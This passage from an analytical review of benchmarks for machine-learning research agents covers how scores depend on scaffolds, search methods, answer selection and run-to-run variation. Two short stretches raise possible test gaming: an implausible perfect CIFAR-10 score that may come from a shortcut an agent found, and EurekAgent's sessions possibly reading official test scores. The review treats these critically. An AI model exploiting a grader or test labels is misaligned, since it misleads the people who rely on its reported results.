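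Colonel Blotto is again the cause. Claude's best attempt scored 0.576, but its best submission scored only 0.228. That made o1-preview's 0.247 the best submission, although o1-preview's best attempt scored 0.248. o1-preview's ratio fell from 2.32 to 1 because Claude didn't submit its best strategy. If o1-preview's submissions were measured against the best attempts, their AUP would be about 1.148, just below the 1.150 for its attempts. Llama and GPT-4o benefited from Claude's poor submission in the same way.

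### The case for a relative score

Nathani and colleagues took AUP from contests in automated machine learning (AutoML), whose entrants write programs that choose and train models without human help. The AutoML Decathlon introduced AUP in 2022 to rank entrants on ten varied tasks, and the AutoML Cup and AlgoPerf, a contest for training methods, later used variants. A relative measure works well in a contest because the organisers have all the entries and score them together. It suits a benchmark less well, because researchers use a benchmark for years and each group compares a different set of agents.

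AUP also needs very little preparation. MLE-bench could score agents by medals only because thousands of people had already competed on the same problems. Nobody has held a contest to write a strategy against MLGym's particular Colonel Blotto opponent, but with AUP a developer can add such a task by supplying starting code and a program that computes a score. Unlike the medal rate, AUP gives credit for every improvement once an agent has beaten the starting code.

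However, a relative score cannot show whether the best agent is any good. Even if every agent does badly, the best of them still has a ratio of 1. *MLS-Bench* lists agents beside the best human methods its developers could reproduce. Across its 12 areas, those methods average 42.6 points, while the first solutions tested by Claude Opus 4.6 average 28.1 and those tested by GPT-5.4 average 19.5. Comparing only the two models would show that Claude was ahead, but not that both were well behind the human methods.

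Another option is to place each score between two fixed points. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* does this for ten MLE-bench competitions, using a submission that does nothing as one point and the gold-medal threshold as the other. In the competition on people's preferences between chatbot answers, these points are errors of 1.096 and 0.984, so an agent with an error of 1.040 is halfway to gold. Its score doesn't depend on which other agents take part, and adding a constant to the metric doesn't change it, since the constant cancels out in the subtraction. MLGym's starting code already provides one fixed point for each task, but someone would have to find a strong reference solution for the other.

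### Later scores on MLGym

*ML-AutoResearch* also reports AUPs for its small Qwen3 models before and after training. The average AUP over three evaluation seeds rose from 0.911 to 0.963 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.892 to 0.973 for the 8-billion, and from 0.929 to 0.984 for the 14-billion. In a separate comparison of best runs, a 14-billion-parameter model with extra training data reached 1.130, against 1.056 for the untrained version.

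The AUP score of 1.130 can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 1.150, because the two come from different sets of agents. The raw scores suggest a much larger gap, which the AUP scores don't show. The trained 14-billion-parameter model from the first comparison averaged 21.4 in the maze, 50.9 on the mountain car and 39.8 in Breakout, while the best attempts in 2025 reached 48.6, 96.3 and 71.4. Part of this gap comes from comparing an average over three runs with the best of four.

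The paper also has an example of a score that changes with the comparison. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model has an average AUP of 0.892 in one table and 1.020 in another. Both tables apparently report the same runs, because the model's raw scores match almost exactly after allowing for different ways of averaging failed runs. In the second table, its AUP is 1.58 with one seed, 0.63 with another and 0.85 with the third. The other three models' AUPs rise and fall with it, which suggests that the scale changed much more from seed to seed than the agents' work did.

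Some of the raw scores are also suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had two valid runs out of three. Its average accuracy was 0.667 with the failed run counted as zero, so both valid runs must have classified every test image correctly. That is implausible for an honestly trained classifier, and a grading error or a shortcut that the agent found is more likely. In a relative measure, a false perfect score also raises the ratios of all the agents that did the task properly, which makes them look worse.

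## How search, time and hardware change the score

A score on any of these benchmarks depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of its MLE-bench attempts with one scaffold and in 0.8% with another. The scaffold controls what the model sees and when the run ends, and it often selects the final answer from the run's many solutions.

### AIDE's tree search

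AIDE, the scaffold behind the best MLE-bench results of 2024, asks the model for one complete Python script at a time and handles everything else itself. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Draft: the model writes a plan of three to five sentences and a script that trains a model, measures its score and writes a submission file. AIDE asks for a fixed number of these drafts.
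2. Run: AIDE runs each script and records the score, or the error message if the script crashes. The score comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which the script splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and averages the results over all five choices of test part.
3. Debug: if a script crashes, the model reads the error message and writes a short diagnosis and a repaired script.
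4. Improve: AIDE takes the script with the best score so far and asks the model for exactly one measurable change.
5. Remember: AIDE adds each design and its score to a running summary, which the model sees whenever it writes a new draft or improvement.

In MLE-bench's experiments, AIDE ran until it reached the 24-hour limit or had produced 500 scripts. It then submitted the predictions from the script with the best validation score.

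Suppose AIDE's first three drafts for the leaf task score 53%, 60% and 57%. It prompts its language model to change the 60% script. The new version scores 58%, so AIDE goes back to the 60% script and tries a different change. That one scores 68% and becomes the new starting point. The scripts form a tree, since each one branches off the script it modifies. A bad idea wastes only the time it took to test. This search is "greedy", meaning it always works on the best solution found so far.

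MLAgentBench's own scaffold and OpenHands, a general-purpose platform for software agents, instead let the model call tools and decide when it has finished. Chan and colleagues tried to discourage early exits by rewriting the description of MLAgentBench's "Final Answer" action to say that the agent should use it only after exhausting all ways to improve, but agents still stopped early.

### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

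Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in all three scaffolds on the full MLE-bench, with 24 hours per competition:

| Scaffold | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAgentBench's scaffold | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

OpenHands produced a valid file almost as often as AIDE but won half as many medals, so most of AIDE's lead came from better solutions. The exact ratios are uncertain because the two tool-calling scaffolds had three runs per competition, and 0.8% of 225 attempts is only about two medals.

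Some of the failures had little to do with machine learning. The MLAgentBench agent often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. With all three scaffolds, agents ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk space, which ended the run. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take.

Switching from MLAgentBench's scaffold to AIDE multiplied GPT-4o's medal rate by about eleven, while switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview within AIDE only doubled it. Scaffold choice still mattered a lot for 2025 models. For what appear to be the 15 high-complexity competitions, *MARS* lists a medal rate of 15.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in AIDE and 33.3% in Famou-Agent, though the two ran on different computers.

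The same scaffold can score differently in a new environment. Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE in their own software and got a medal rate 10.68 percentage points higher than Chan and colleagues had reported. They also used newer models and a much more powerful graphics chip (GPU), an Nvidia H200, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the software.

### Hardware, time and cost

Chan and colleagues tested whether hardware mattered by running GPT-4o with AIDE on three machines. The agent won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with the standard single GPU and 10.2% with two. The standard errors are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so there is no clear difference. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. GPT-4o probably wrote solutions too simple to need much computing power. This result may not hold for current agents, which sometimes fine-tune large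 image or audio models.

Extra time helped a little. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, or about two more competitions out of 75, when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and a limit of 5,000 scripts instead of 500. Every hour, Chan and colleagues graded the solution that AIDE rated best so far. They found that the agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest slowly. Sometimes the number of medals fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with one that scored better on the validation data but worse on the test data.

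Later developers have used quite different budgets. *MLEvolve* (2026) allows 12 hours per competition but works on three branches of its search at once. The full version of *AIRA_2* uses eight GPUs. A leaderboard that lists only hours doesn't show the parallel search or the number of GPUs.

A pass through MLE-bench usually takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and would take 7,500 at 100 hours per competition. In 2024, o1-preview with AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per pass, or about 1.7 million and 0.2 million per competition. Most research groups can't afford many passes, so few rerun other people's agents under their own conditions.

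### Picking the final answer

By the end of a run, an agent may have dozens of solutions, but it can submit only one. The reported score can be that of the solution the agent or its scaffold chose (self-selection) or the one that scored best on the test set (oracle selection). Oracle selection needs the hidden answers, so nobody could use it on a real problem, but comparing the two scores shows how much an agent's score drops when it chooses badly.

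Choosing is difficult because the highest measured score is partly luck, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good model variants. How much luck depends on the number of solutions. If they are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner will on average look better than it really is by this much:

| Number of solutions | Excess of the winner's score, in standard errors |
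|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

If 50 models each have a true accuracy of 66% and are tested on the leaf agent's 2,000 validation photographs, 2.25 standard errors is about 2.4 percentage points.

In practice, the errors are correlated, because the agent usually tests all its models on the same photographs and many of them fail on the same blurry ones. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the error moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which model wins. With a correlation of 0.75, the winner of the 50 would look about 1.1 standard errors too good, half as much as before.

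If the 50 models are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the one with the highest validation score, although that score will overstate the model's test accuracy. But when some models are better than others, it can pick a worse one. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 67% and the other 49 have 66%. With independent errors, the better model would get the highest validation score only about one time in eight.

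In MLE-bench, the agent uses its own validation scores to choose which solution to submit, and the benchmark grades that solution on different data. A lucky validation score therefore doesn't raise the medal rate, but it can lead the agent to submit the wrong solution. On MLE-bench Lite, Toledo and colleagues found that choosing by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method, which is two or three of the 22 competitions. No agent could recover all of this, because choosing by test score also favours solutions that were lucky on the test set.

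MLGym agents can use the test score itself to choose what to submit, so any luck in that score stays in the result. The effect is fairly small on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. If 50 models each had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the best test score would be about 0.8 points too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over o1-preview was larger, at 3.8 points. Luck matters more when results are close. On the 3-SAT task, o1-preview's best attempt took 13.65 seconds and its best submission took 13.83. Timings of the same code could easily vary by that 0.18-second difference.

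### Good attempts that agents did not submit

Even with their test scores in view, MLGym agents often failed to submit their best solution. In the results that Nathani and colleagues published, there are 63 combinations of model and task with at least one valid solution. In 26 of them, the best submission is worse than the best attempt. Most of these differences are tiny, but seven are larger than 5%:

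| Task | Model | Starting code | Best attempt | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 0.298 | 0.125 |
| Photo captions | GPT-4o | 0.279 | 0.176 | 0.111 |
| Colonel Blotto | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.248 | 0.576 | 0.228 |
| Colonel Blotto | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.248 | 0.249 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.840 | 0.758 |
| Breakout | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8 | 35.0 | 17.7 |
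| Maze | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 27.9 | 22.9 |

On the captioning task, which uses the MS-COCO photo collection, only Claude and Llama beat the starting code, which scores 0.279. One of Claude's four runs reached 0.298 at one point, but none of the four finished above 0.125, so submitting the starting code unchanged would have scored higher.

Nathani and colleagues point out that an agent has to remember its best attempt and recover from later mistakes. The agents could see only their last five commands, so they could easily lose track of an earlier success. A scaffold could prevent most of this by saving a copy of the agent's work after each check and submitting the best one. AIDE already does something similar with its validation scores. On MLGym, such a scaffold would raise the submitted scores, but it would also be choosing submissions by their test scores.

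### Better searches and more varied ideas

Toledo and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated search than AIDE's greedy one would win more medals. They separated an agent into its search policy, which picks the next solution to work on, and its operators, the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving solutions. They then replaced the greedy policy with two alternatives, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and builds new ones from them.

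According to *ScienceFlow*'s summary of the result, the more advanced searches brought only marginal gains with AIDE's original operators. Choosing a better script to edit doesn't help much if the model's edits are poor. Toledo and colleagues then wrote better operators, including one that combines two solutions, and the choice of search began to matter. Their best combination of search and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%.

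The May 2026 version of *FML-bench* also found that a complex search doesn't guarantee a good result. On its 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four agents tested. Greedy search tended to work better on tasks where many changes bring an improvement, while broader searches tended to work better where few do. An agent that started greedy and broadened its search when progress stalled beat all six of the others.

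An agent can also widen its search by proposing more varied ideas. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench and found that agents with more diverse ideas did better, across various models and scaffolds. It measured diversity by the variety of models an agent plans to build at the start. Better agents might simply have more ideas, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. When they changed the prompt to make an agent's ideas more alike, its performance fell.

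The evidence from *FML-bench* is mixed. Its October 2025 version, with eight research problems, found that diversity was associated with larger improvements. The 2026 version found no significant link between diversity and the final result, and agents did better if they settled on an approach early and explored in a consistent direction. The starting point may explain part of the disagreement with the MLE-bench study. *FML-bench* agents begin with code from established research projects, while MLE-bench agents start from scratch, where having several different plans makes an agent less likely to fail completely if one doesn't work.

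### How much scaffold does a strong model need?

AIDE's design made sense for models that could only return text. Newer models have been trained extensively to use tools and can work on a problem for hours. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested which parts of a scaffold still help such models. They kept the model, the time limit and the hardware (one Nvidia A100 GPU) fixed and changed the scaffold one part at a time. Most of the tests used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on about 30 MLE-bench competitions, of which only five were low-complexity.

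The study first compared two ways of producing a single solution within six hours. In the "chat" version, the model received a summary of the data and had to return a complete script, much as in AIDE. In the other, it worked in a coding tool where it could look at the data, edit files and run commands. The coding tool improved the results more than any other change in the study. Even Gemma 4, a much weaker model, did better with it. In 2024, GPT-4o did worse with tools than with AIDE, so newer models' training in tool use has apparently reversed the result.

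Next, Brilliantov and colleagues joined many of these coding sessions into a 24-hour search, using four different methods. They compared these with an agent they call Malena, which works in one continuous session. Malena has a few small tools, for example to check the remaining time and to register a submission, and a short message tells it to carry on whenever it stops early. The scores are the average percentage of human leaderboard entries that each agent beat:

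| Method | What it does next | Self-selected | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | Continues the same session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | Balances high scores against rarely tried solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | Improves the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | Improves the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-N | Starts again from nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

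The four searches did not differ significantly from one another. Malena won medals in 59.4% of attempts, between 6.6 and 11.9 percentage points more than each of them, and these differences were significant.

Malena and Best-of-N found almost equally good solutions, with oracle scores of 71.2 and 71.0. Malena's five-point lead comes almost entirely from choosing better among them. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena chooses better because it keeps the same validation data throughout a session. Each Best-of-N session makes its own split of the data, so a solution that scores 0.90 on one split may be worse than one that scores 0.89 on another. In a separate 12-hour test, they gave all the sessions a common starting solution with a shared validation method. The gap between the oracle and final scores shrank from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the agents also found worse solutions, so the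 final score didn't improve.

Adding more agents didn't help either. On 14 of the competitions, Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of attempts. The rate was 45.2% when it could hand work to subagents and 52.4% when three copies worked in parallel, but neither change was statistically clear. When the three copies could also message one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, a clear drop.

Small details of the scaffold also affected scores. Malena's medal rate on the larger set of competitions fell from 59.4% to 50.6% without the tools for checking time and hardware and for running jobs in the background. Automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered it to 48.9%, possibly because they distracted the model.

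Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 competitions, after repairing faults in four of them. All the agents had 24 hours. The figures are medal rates:

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | not tested |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
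| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | not tested | 24.4% | 34.4% | not tested |

With GLM 5.2, Malena was clearly ahead of all four. With Kimi K3 it tied with Arbor on medals, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash its differences from Arbor and AiScientist were within the error. An elaborate scaffold had a clear advantage only with Gemma 4, the weakest model, where MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries on average and Malena beat 32.4%. Weak models apparently benefit from a scaffold that plans their work, while strong ones mostly plan it themselves. Du and colleagues also found little difference between MLExpert's scaffold and general coding tools for strong models, which fits this conclusion.

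Malena runs as a single long session, a simple design that uses many tokens because it sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. With GLM 5.2, the tokens for one run cost about $12.12, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Renting the GPU for 24 hours still costs more than the tokens, at between $24 and $85.

Much of that GPU time brings little improvement. With GLM 5.2, the agents' scores rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten, with occasional jumps later. But a short run can go differently from the first hours of a longer one. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave Malena different time limits, its scores at the same hour varied considerably, which suggests that it plans its work around the time available.

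The published scaffolds did much worse here than in their developers' own tests, which weakens the comparison with them. MLEvolve's leaderboard entry, which uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has a medal rate of 61.3% on all 75 competitions. With GLM 5.2, MLEvolve scored 39.2% on the 30 competitions used here. These include fewer easy ones, but that explains very little of the drop, because MLEvolve's leaderboard rates for low, medium and high complexity would give about 59% on this mix. ScienceFlow's developers reported 70.2% on the full benchmark, but it got 24.4% here with GLM 5.2. The change of language model probably accounts for much of MLEvolve's drop, but a scaffold built around one model may also work badly with another.

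Brilliantov and colleagues found several such problems and fixed them before the final comparison. MLEvolve required the model to reply through a particular tool, and every such call failed with GLM 5.2. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned for so long before each reply that MLEvolve completed only 18.5 solutions per run. At the medium setting, MLEvolve completed 62.8, and its medal rate on ten competitions rose from 0% to 25%. Other problems of this kind may remain. The study is good evidence that a plain session is a strong baseline and that these scaffolds don't automatically improve a new model, but it is weaker evidence that they add nothing to the models they were designed for.

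## Variation between runs and what averages hide

An agent rarely produces the same solution twice, even with the same task, scaffold and time limit. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, the models that agents train start from random numbers, and one early decision can change the rest of a run. Chan and colleagues note in their repository that MLE-bench's tasks and grading are deterministic but agents "can be quite high-variance". A medal rate of 40% could come from an agent that always earns medals in the same 40% of competitions, or from one that has a 40% chance of a medal in every competition.

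Anyone who wants to rely on an agent has at least four questions about it:

- Does a run end with a result that the benchmark can grade?
- If the agent succeeds at a task once, will it succeed again?
- How bad is the result when it fails?
- Does the agent know that it has failed?

| Question | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench | MLGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable result | Missing results count as failures | Valid-submission rate | Counts of failed and incomplete runs |
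| Repeated success | Success rate for each task, over 8 or 25 runs | Medal rates for one attempt and for several | No answer, since it reports the best of four runs |
| Severity of failure | Average improvement, valid submissions only | Share of attempts above the median | Little, for the same reason |
| Awareness of failure | People read the logs for one task | No measure | No measure |

### Runs without a gradable result

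In 2024, o1-preview produced a valid submission in 82.8% of its attempts at MLE-bench and GPT-4o in 54.9%, both with the AIDE scaffold. The rate was 51.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.3% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Chan and colleagues also found that o1-preview left a submission file in 98.4% of attempts, so nearly all of its failures to make a valid submission were invalid files rather than missing ones. The validation server would have reported the fault if the agent had used it. GPT-4o left no file in 29.3% of attempts and an invalid one in another 15.8%.

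Nathani and colleagues examined 220 MLGym runs, four for each of five models on each of 11 tasks. They call a run "failed" if it ends in an error without producing a valid solution, and "incomplete" if it ends in an error after getting at least one test score. Evaluation errors, which usually meant that the submission was missing or had the wrong format, made up 75% of the errors that ended runs. This is a share of errors, so it does not show what share of runs failed. The next most common error for the three strongest models was reaching the spending limit.

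GPT-4o had the most failed runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that never submitted an invalid solution. Many of o1-preview's runs were incomplete, but it produced at least one valid solution for every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a high failure rate even though it came second in MLGym's ranking by best attempts.

The strongest agents of 2026 almost always produce valid submissions on MLE-bench. Chen and colleagues report valid submissions in all 75 competitions for their own agent and a rate of 100% for MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Other results are slightly less consistent. *MARS* lists ML-Master 2.0 at 100% on the low-complexity competitions and 93.9% on the medium ones. It lists AIRA-dojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 89.4% ± 8.4 on the low-complexity set, which fits three runs with 16, 21 and 22 valid files out of 22. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the same scaffold got 100%.

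Some failures in the published figures are missing data. When a developer submits incomplete runs, the MLE-bench leaderboard fills the gaps with failing scores. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), the paper on ML-Master 2.0, does the same for the rivals it lists, and *Praxist* (2026), about another research agent, counts a competition without a final score as one without a medal. This stops developers from raising their scores by leaving out bad results, but it also makes a crashed computer look the same as an agent that could not do the task.

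### How bad the failures are

A valid file may still contain useless predictions. MLE-bench's published rates make it possible to sort attempts into four groups, by subtracting each rate from the next:

| Agent | No valid file | Valid, but not above the median | Above the median, no medal | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o (2024) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| AIDE, o1-preview (2024) | 17.2% | 53.4% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
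| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 0% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 65.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' agent, 48 hours (2026) | 0% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% |

More than half of o1-preview's attempts ended with a valid file that did not beat the median human team. By 2026, between a sixth and a quarter of attempts ended this way, and every attempt produced something to grade.

The group below the median includes both agents that narrowly missed it and agents whose predictions were no better than guessing, a difference that matters a lot to someone who plans to use the model. MLGym's fixed penalty for failing to beat the starting code also hides this difference. MLAgentBench's average improvement falls when an agent makes a model worse, but a few large gains can cancel out many losses.

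### Pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens when an agent makes several attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the agent has a probability p of succeeding each time, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Nobody knows p, so a tester runs the agent n times on each task, counts the successes c, and uses these estimates:

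pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction in the first formula is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run failed, and the fraction in the second is the share in which every run succeeded.

Suppose the leaf-recognition agent makes 16 attempts and wins a medal in four of them. Pass@1 and pass^1 are then both 25%. Of the 12,870 possible groups of eight attempts, 495 contain no medal, so pass@8, the estimated chance of winning at least one medal in eight attempts, is 96%. Both attempts won medals in only six of the 120 possible pairs, so pass^2, the estimated chance of winning medals in two out of two attempts, is 5%.

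Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition in MLE-bench. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with at least one success in eight attempts. If it had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have brought a medal in 77% of them (1 − 0.831⁸). The actual figure is less than half of that, so the successes must be concentrated in some of the competitions, and in most of the others all eight attempts failed.

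o1-preview's medal rate was 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight, a ratio of about 0.50. So in the competitions where it won at least one medal in eight attempts, it won one in about half of the attempts on average. GPT-4o's results show the same pattern at lower rates. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, but would have reached 42% if it had the same 8.7% chance in every competition.

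An average of one half can still mean very different things. Here are two invented patterns, both of which roughly reproduce o1-preview's published figures:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions it always wins a medal in | 0 | 10 |
| Competitions it sometimes wins a medal in | 26, with a 49% chance in each | 27, with a 10% chance in each |
| Competitions it never wins a medal in | 49 | 38 |
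| Pass@1 | 17% | 17% |
| Pass@8 | 35% | 34% |
| Pass^8 | 0.1% | 13% |

The agent is unreliable everywhere in pattern A, but in pattern B a user could depend on it in ten competitions. Pass^8 can distinguish the two patterns, while pass@1 and pass@8 together cannot. The MLE-bench leaderboard marks o1-preview's grading reports as available, so anyone could calculate its pass^8.

The published figures for *ScienceFlow*, a 2026 agent, nearly determine how often it wins a medal in all three runs. If the ± in its medal rate of 70.22% ± 1.18 is a standard error, then the runs must have won 51, 53 and 54 medals, all within the same 54 competitions. The agent therefore won a medal in all three runs in either 50 or 51 competitions. That makes pass^3, the share of competitions with a medal in every run, 67% or 68%, only slightly below the 72% for pass@3, the share with a medal in at least one run.

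In the 54 competitions where ScienceFlow won at least one medal, it won 158 medals in 162 attempts, or 98%. The figure for o1-preview is about 50%, but it is based on eight attempts per competition rather than three. More attempts bring in more competitions where the agent rarely succeeds, which lowers the figure. Even with three attempts, though, o1-preview's figure would be only 56% in pattern A and 73% in pattern B. ScienceFlow was therefore better and much more consistent, at least with the language model its developers chose.

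Other recent agents also tend to succeed every time or never. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully completed 42 of them in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. That gives 87.2% for pass@1, 88.0% for pass@5 and 84.0% for pass^5. With so little variation between runs, more attempts at the same tasks would hardly raise the score. The tasks took about a minute and a half each, so the results are little guide to 24-hour runs, but the table of repeated runs is a good model for reporting them.

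### Why the best of four runs hides this

MLGym publishes only the best of an agent's four runs, so readers can't work out the other three results. An agent that gets 85% accuracy in all four runs has the same score as one that gets 85% once and crashes three times.

This way of reporting can favour the less reliable agent. Suppose one agent's accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another's averages 66% with a standard deviation of 8. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of four runs averages about one standard deviation above the mean, which is 72% for the first agent and 74% for the second. The second agent therefore ranks higher, although it is usually worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can rank high despite its high failure rate for the same reason.

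A best-of-four score shows how every run went only when all four fail, as GPT-4o's did on Breakout and Llama's did on language modelling. Even then, it is fairly weak evidence of how reliable the agent is, because an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail all four runs about 6% of the time.

MLAgentBench reported the share of runs that succeeded on each task, which is more useful here. GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of its runs on sorting scientific papers. If that was seven runs out of eight, then 21 of the 28 pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 75%.

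### What a "±" covers

Chan and colleagues ask developers to run MLE-bench at least three times and to report the mean "± one standard error of the mean". The standard error is

SE = s / √n

where n is the number of complete passes through the benchmark and s is the standard deviation of their medal rates. It estimates how far the average would typically move if the same agent repeated the same competitions.

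Two agents on the leaderboard, Famou-Agent and CAIR MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, have a score of 33.33 ± 0.00 on the 15 high-complexity competitions. Each agent therefore won exactly five medals in every one of its three runs, though not necessarily in the same competitions. An agent that won medals in five new competitions in each run would have the same score, but its pass@3 would be 100% and its pass^3 would be zero.

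The ± also leaves out the uncertainty from testing on only 15 competitions. Most people want to know how the agent would do on similar problems, and for that purpose the sample size is 15, however many times the agent repeats each competition.

For five successes in 15 competitions, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 12% to 62%. If the true rate were 12%, five or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 62%, five or fewer would be just as rare. People selected the 15 competitions by hand, but even this wide interval assumes they are a random sample of similar problems.

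The reported error can depend heavily on the formula used, as it does for another agent, Operand ensemble. It won nine medals in 45 attempts at the high-complexity competitions, or 20%. An earlier version of the leaderboard listed this as 20.00 ± 5.96, and the current one lists it as 20.00 ± 0.00. The 5.96 is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 45) as a percentage, which treats the 45 attempts as independent. The 0.00 measures only the differences between the three passes, each of which won three medals.

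A standard error based on three passes is very uncertain, so a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with about 2 when there are many passes. For ScienceFlow's score of 70.22% ± 1.18, that gives roughly 65% to 75%. This interval covers only variation between repeats of the same 75 competitions.

Calculating a standard error across passes requires more than one pass. The Orze team (2026) nevertheless reported a result of 90.91% with "± 0.00 SEM" on MLE-bench Lite for its agent of the same name, while stating that the result came from one pass. The agent won 20 medals in 22 competitions, for which the 95% interval is 71% to 99%. *Praxist*, which also has one pass for each version of its agent, handles this better by warning that the medal rates do not show how much results would vary between repeated passes. Chen and colleagues' 76.0% also comes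 from a single pass, and its interval is roughly 65% to 85%.

### EurekAgent's six medals out of seven

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) described a scaffold that manages sessions of a general coding tool. The first session sets up the computer. Then, in each round, one session proposes up to three ideas and separate sessions develop them in parallel. The paper reported that the scaffold, using the open-weight model GLM-5.1, had a medal rate of 85.71% on seven MLE-bench Lite competitions, while five other agents each had 71.43%.

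These percentages come from one run of each of seven competitions, so they mean six medals against five. The 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is 42% to nearly 100%. An agent with a true medal rate of 71% would win at least six medals out of seven in 36% of cases, so chance alone could easily produce this lead.

Xin and colleagues chose the seven competitions to limit cost while keeping some variety. They sorted the 22 Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals in them, then sampled two easy ones, two medium ones and three hard ones. In two of the hard ones, earlier agents had won medals in only 0.4% of attempts. This selection avoids favoring easy tasks, but the result does not estimate the agent's medal rate on all of Lite. Two of the seven have crowded leaderboards, and a third is the cactus competition, where only a perfect score wins a medal.

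Where the rival agents' results came from several runs, Xin and colleagues used the upper end of the reported range, which favored the rivals. But EurekAgent's design lets its sessions send solutions to a hidden grading program and see the official score. If that program used the real test labels in these competitions, EurekAgent had feedback that agents don't normally get on MLE-bench.

Other developers also drop competitions. *MLE-World* leaves out five of the 22 Lite competitions because its agents rarely make progress on them. This makes sense for comparing versions of one agent, since a task that every version fails doesn't show which is better. But the average over the remaining 17 is bound to be higher than the average over all 22.

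### ResearchGym: one run in 15

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested reliability on harder work in *ResearchGym*. They used a language model to narrow 1,387 papers recognized at major conferences in 2025 down to 90, then selected five by hand. For each paper, they gave the agent the data, the evaluation program and the older methods used for comparison, but removed the new method. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the strongest older one, which served as the baseline.

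The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings, and each task has one primary sub-task. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task, allowing 12 hours and $10 of language-model use per run. The agent could search the web, but the researchers blocked results later than October 2024 and 160 web addresses connected with the papers.

In 12 of the 15 runs, the agent produced a gradable result on the primary sub-task. On average it completed 26.5% of all the sub-tasks. It beat the baseline in one run out of 15, or 6.7%. The table shows one metric for each task, and the higher score is better in every row:

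| Task | Average of three runs ± standard deviation | Best run | Baseline | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
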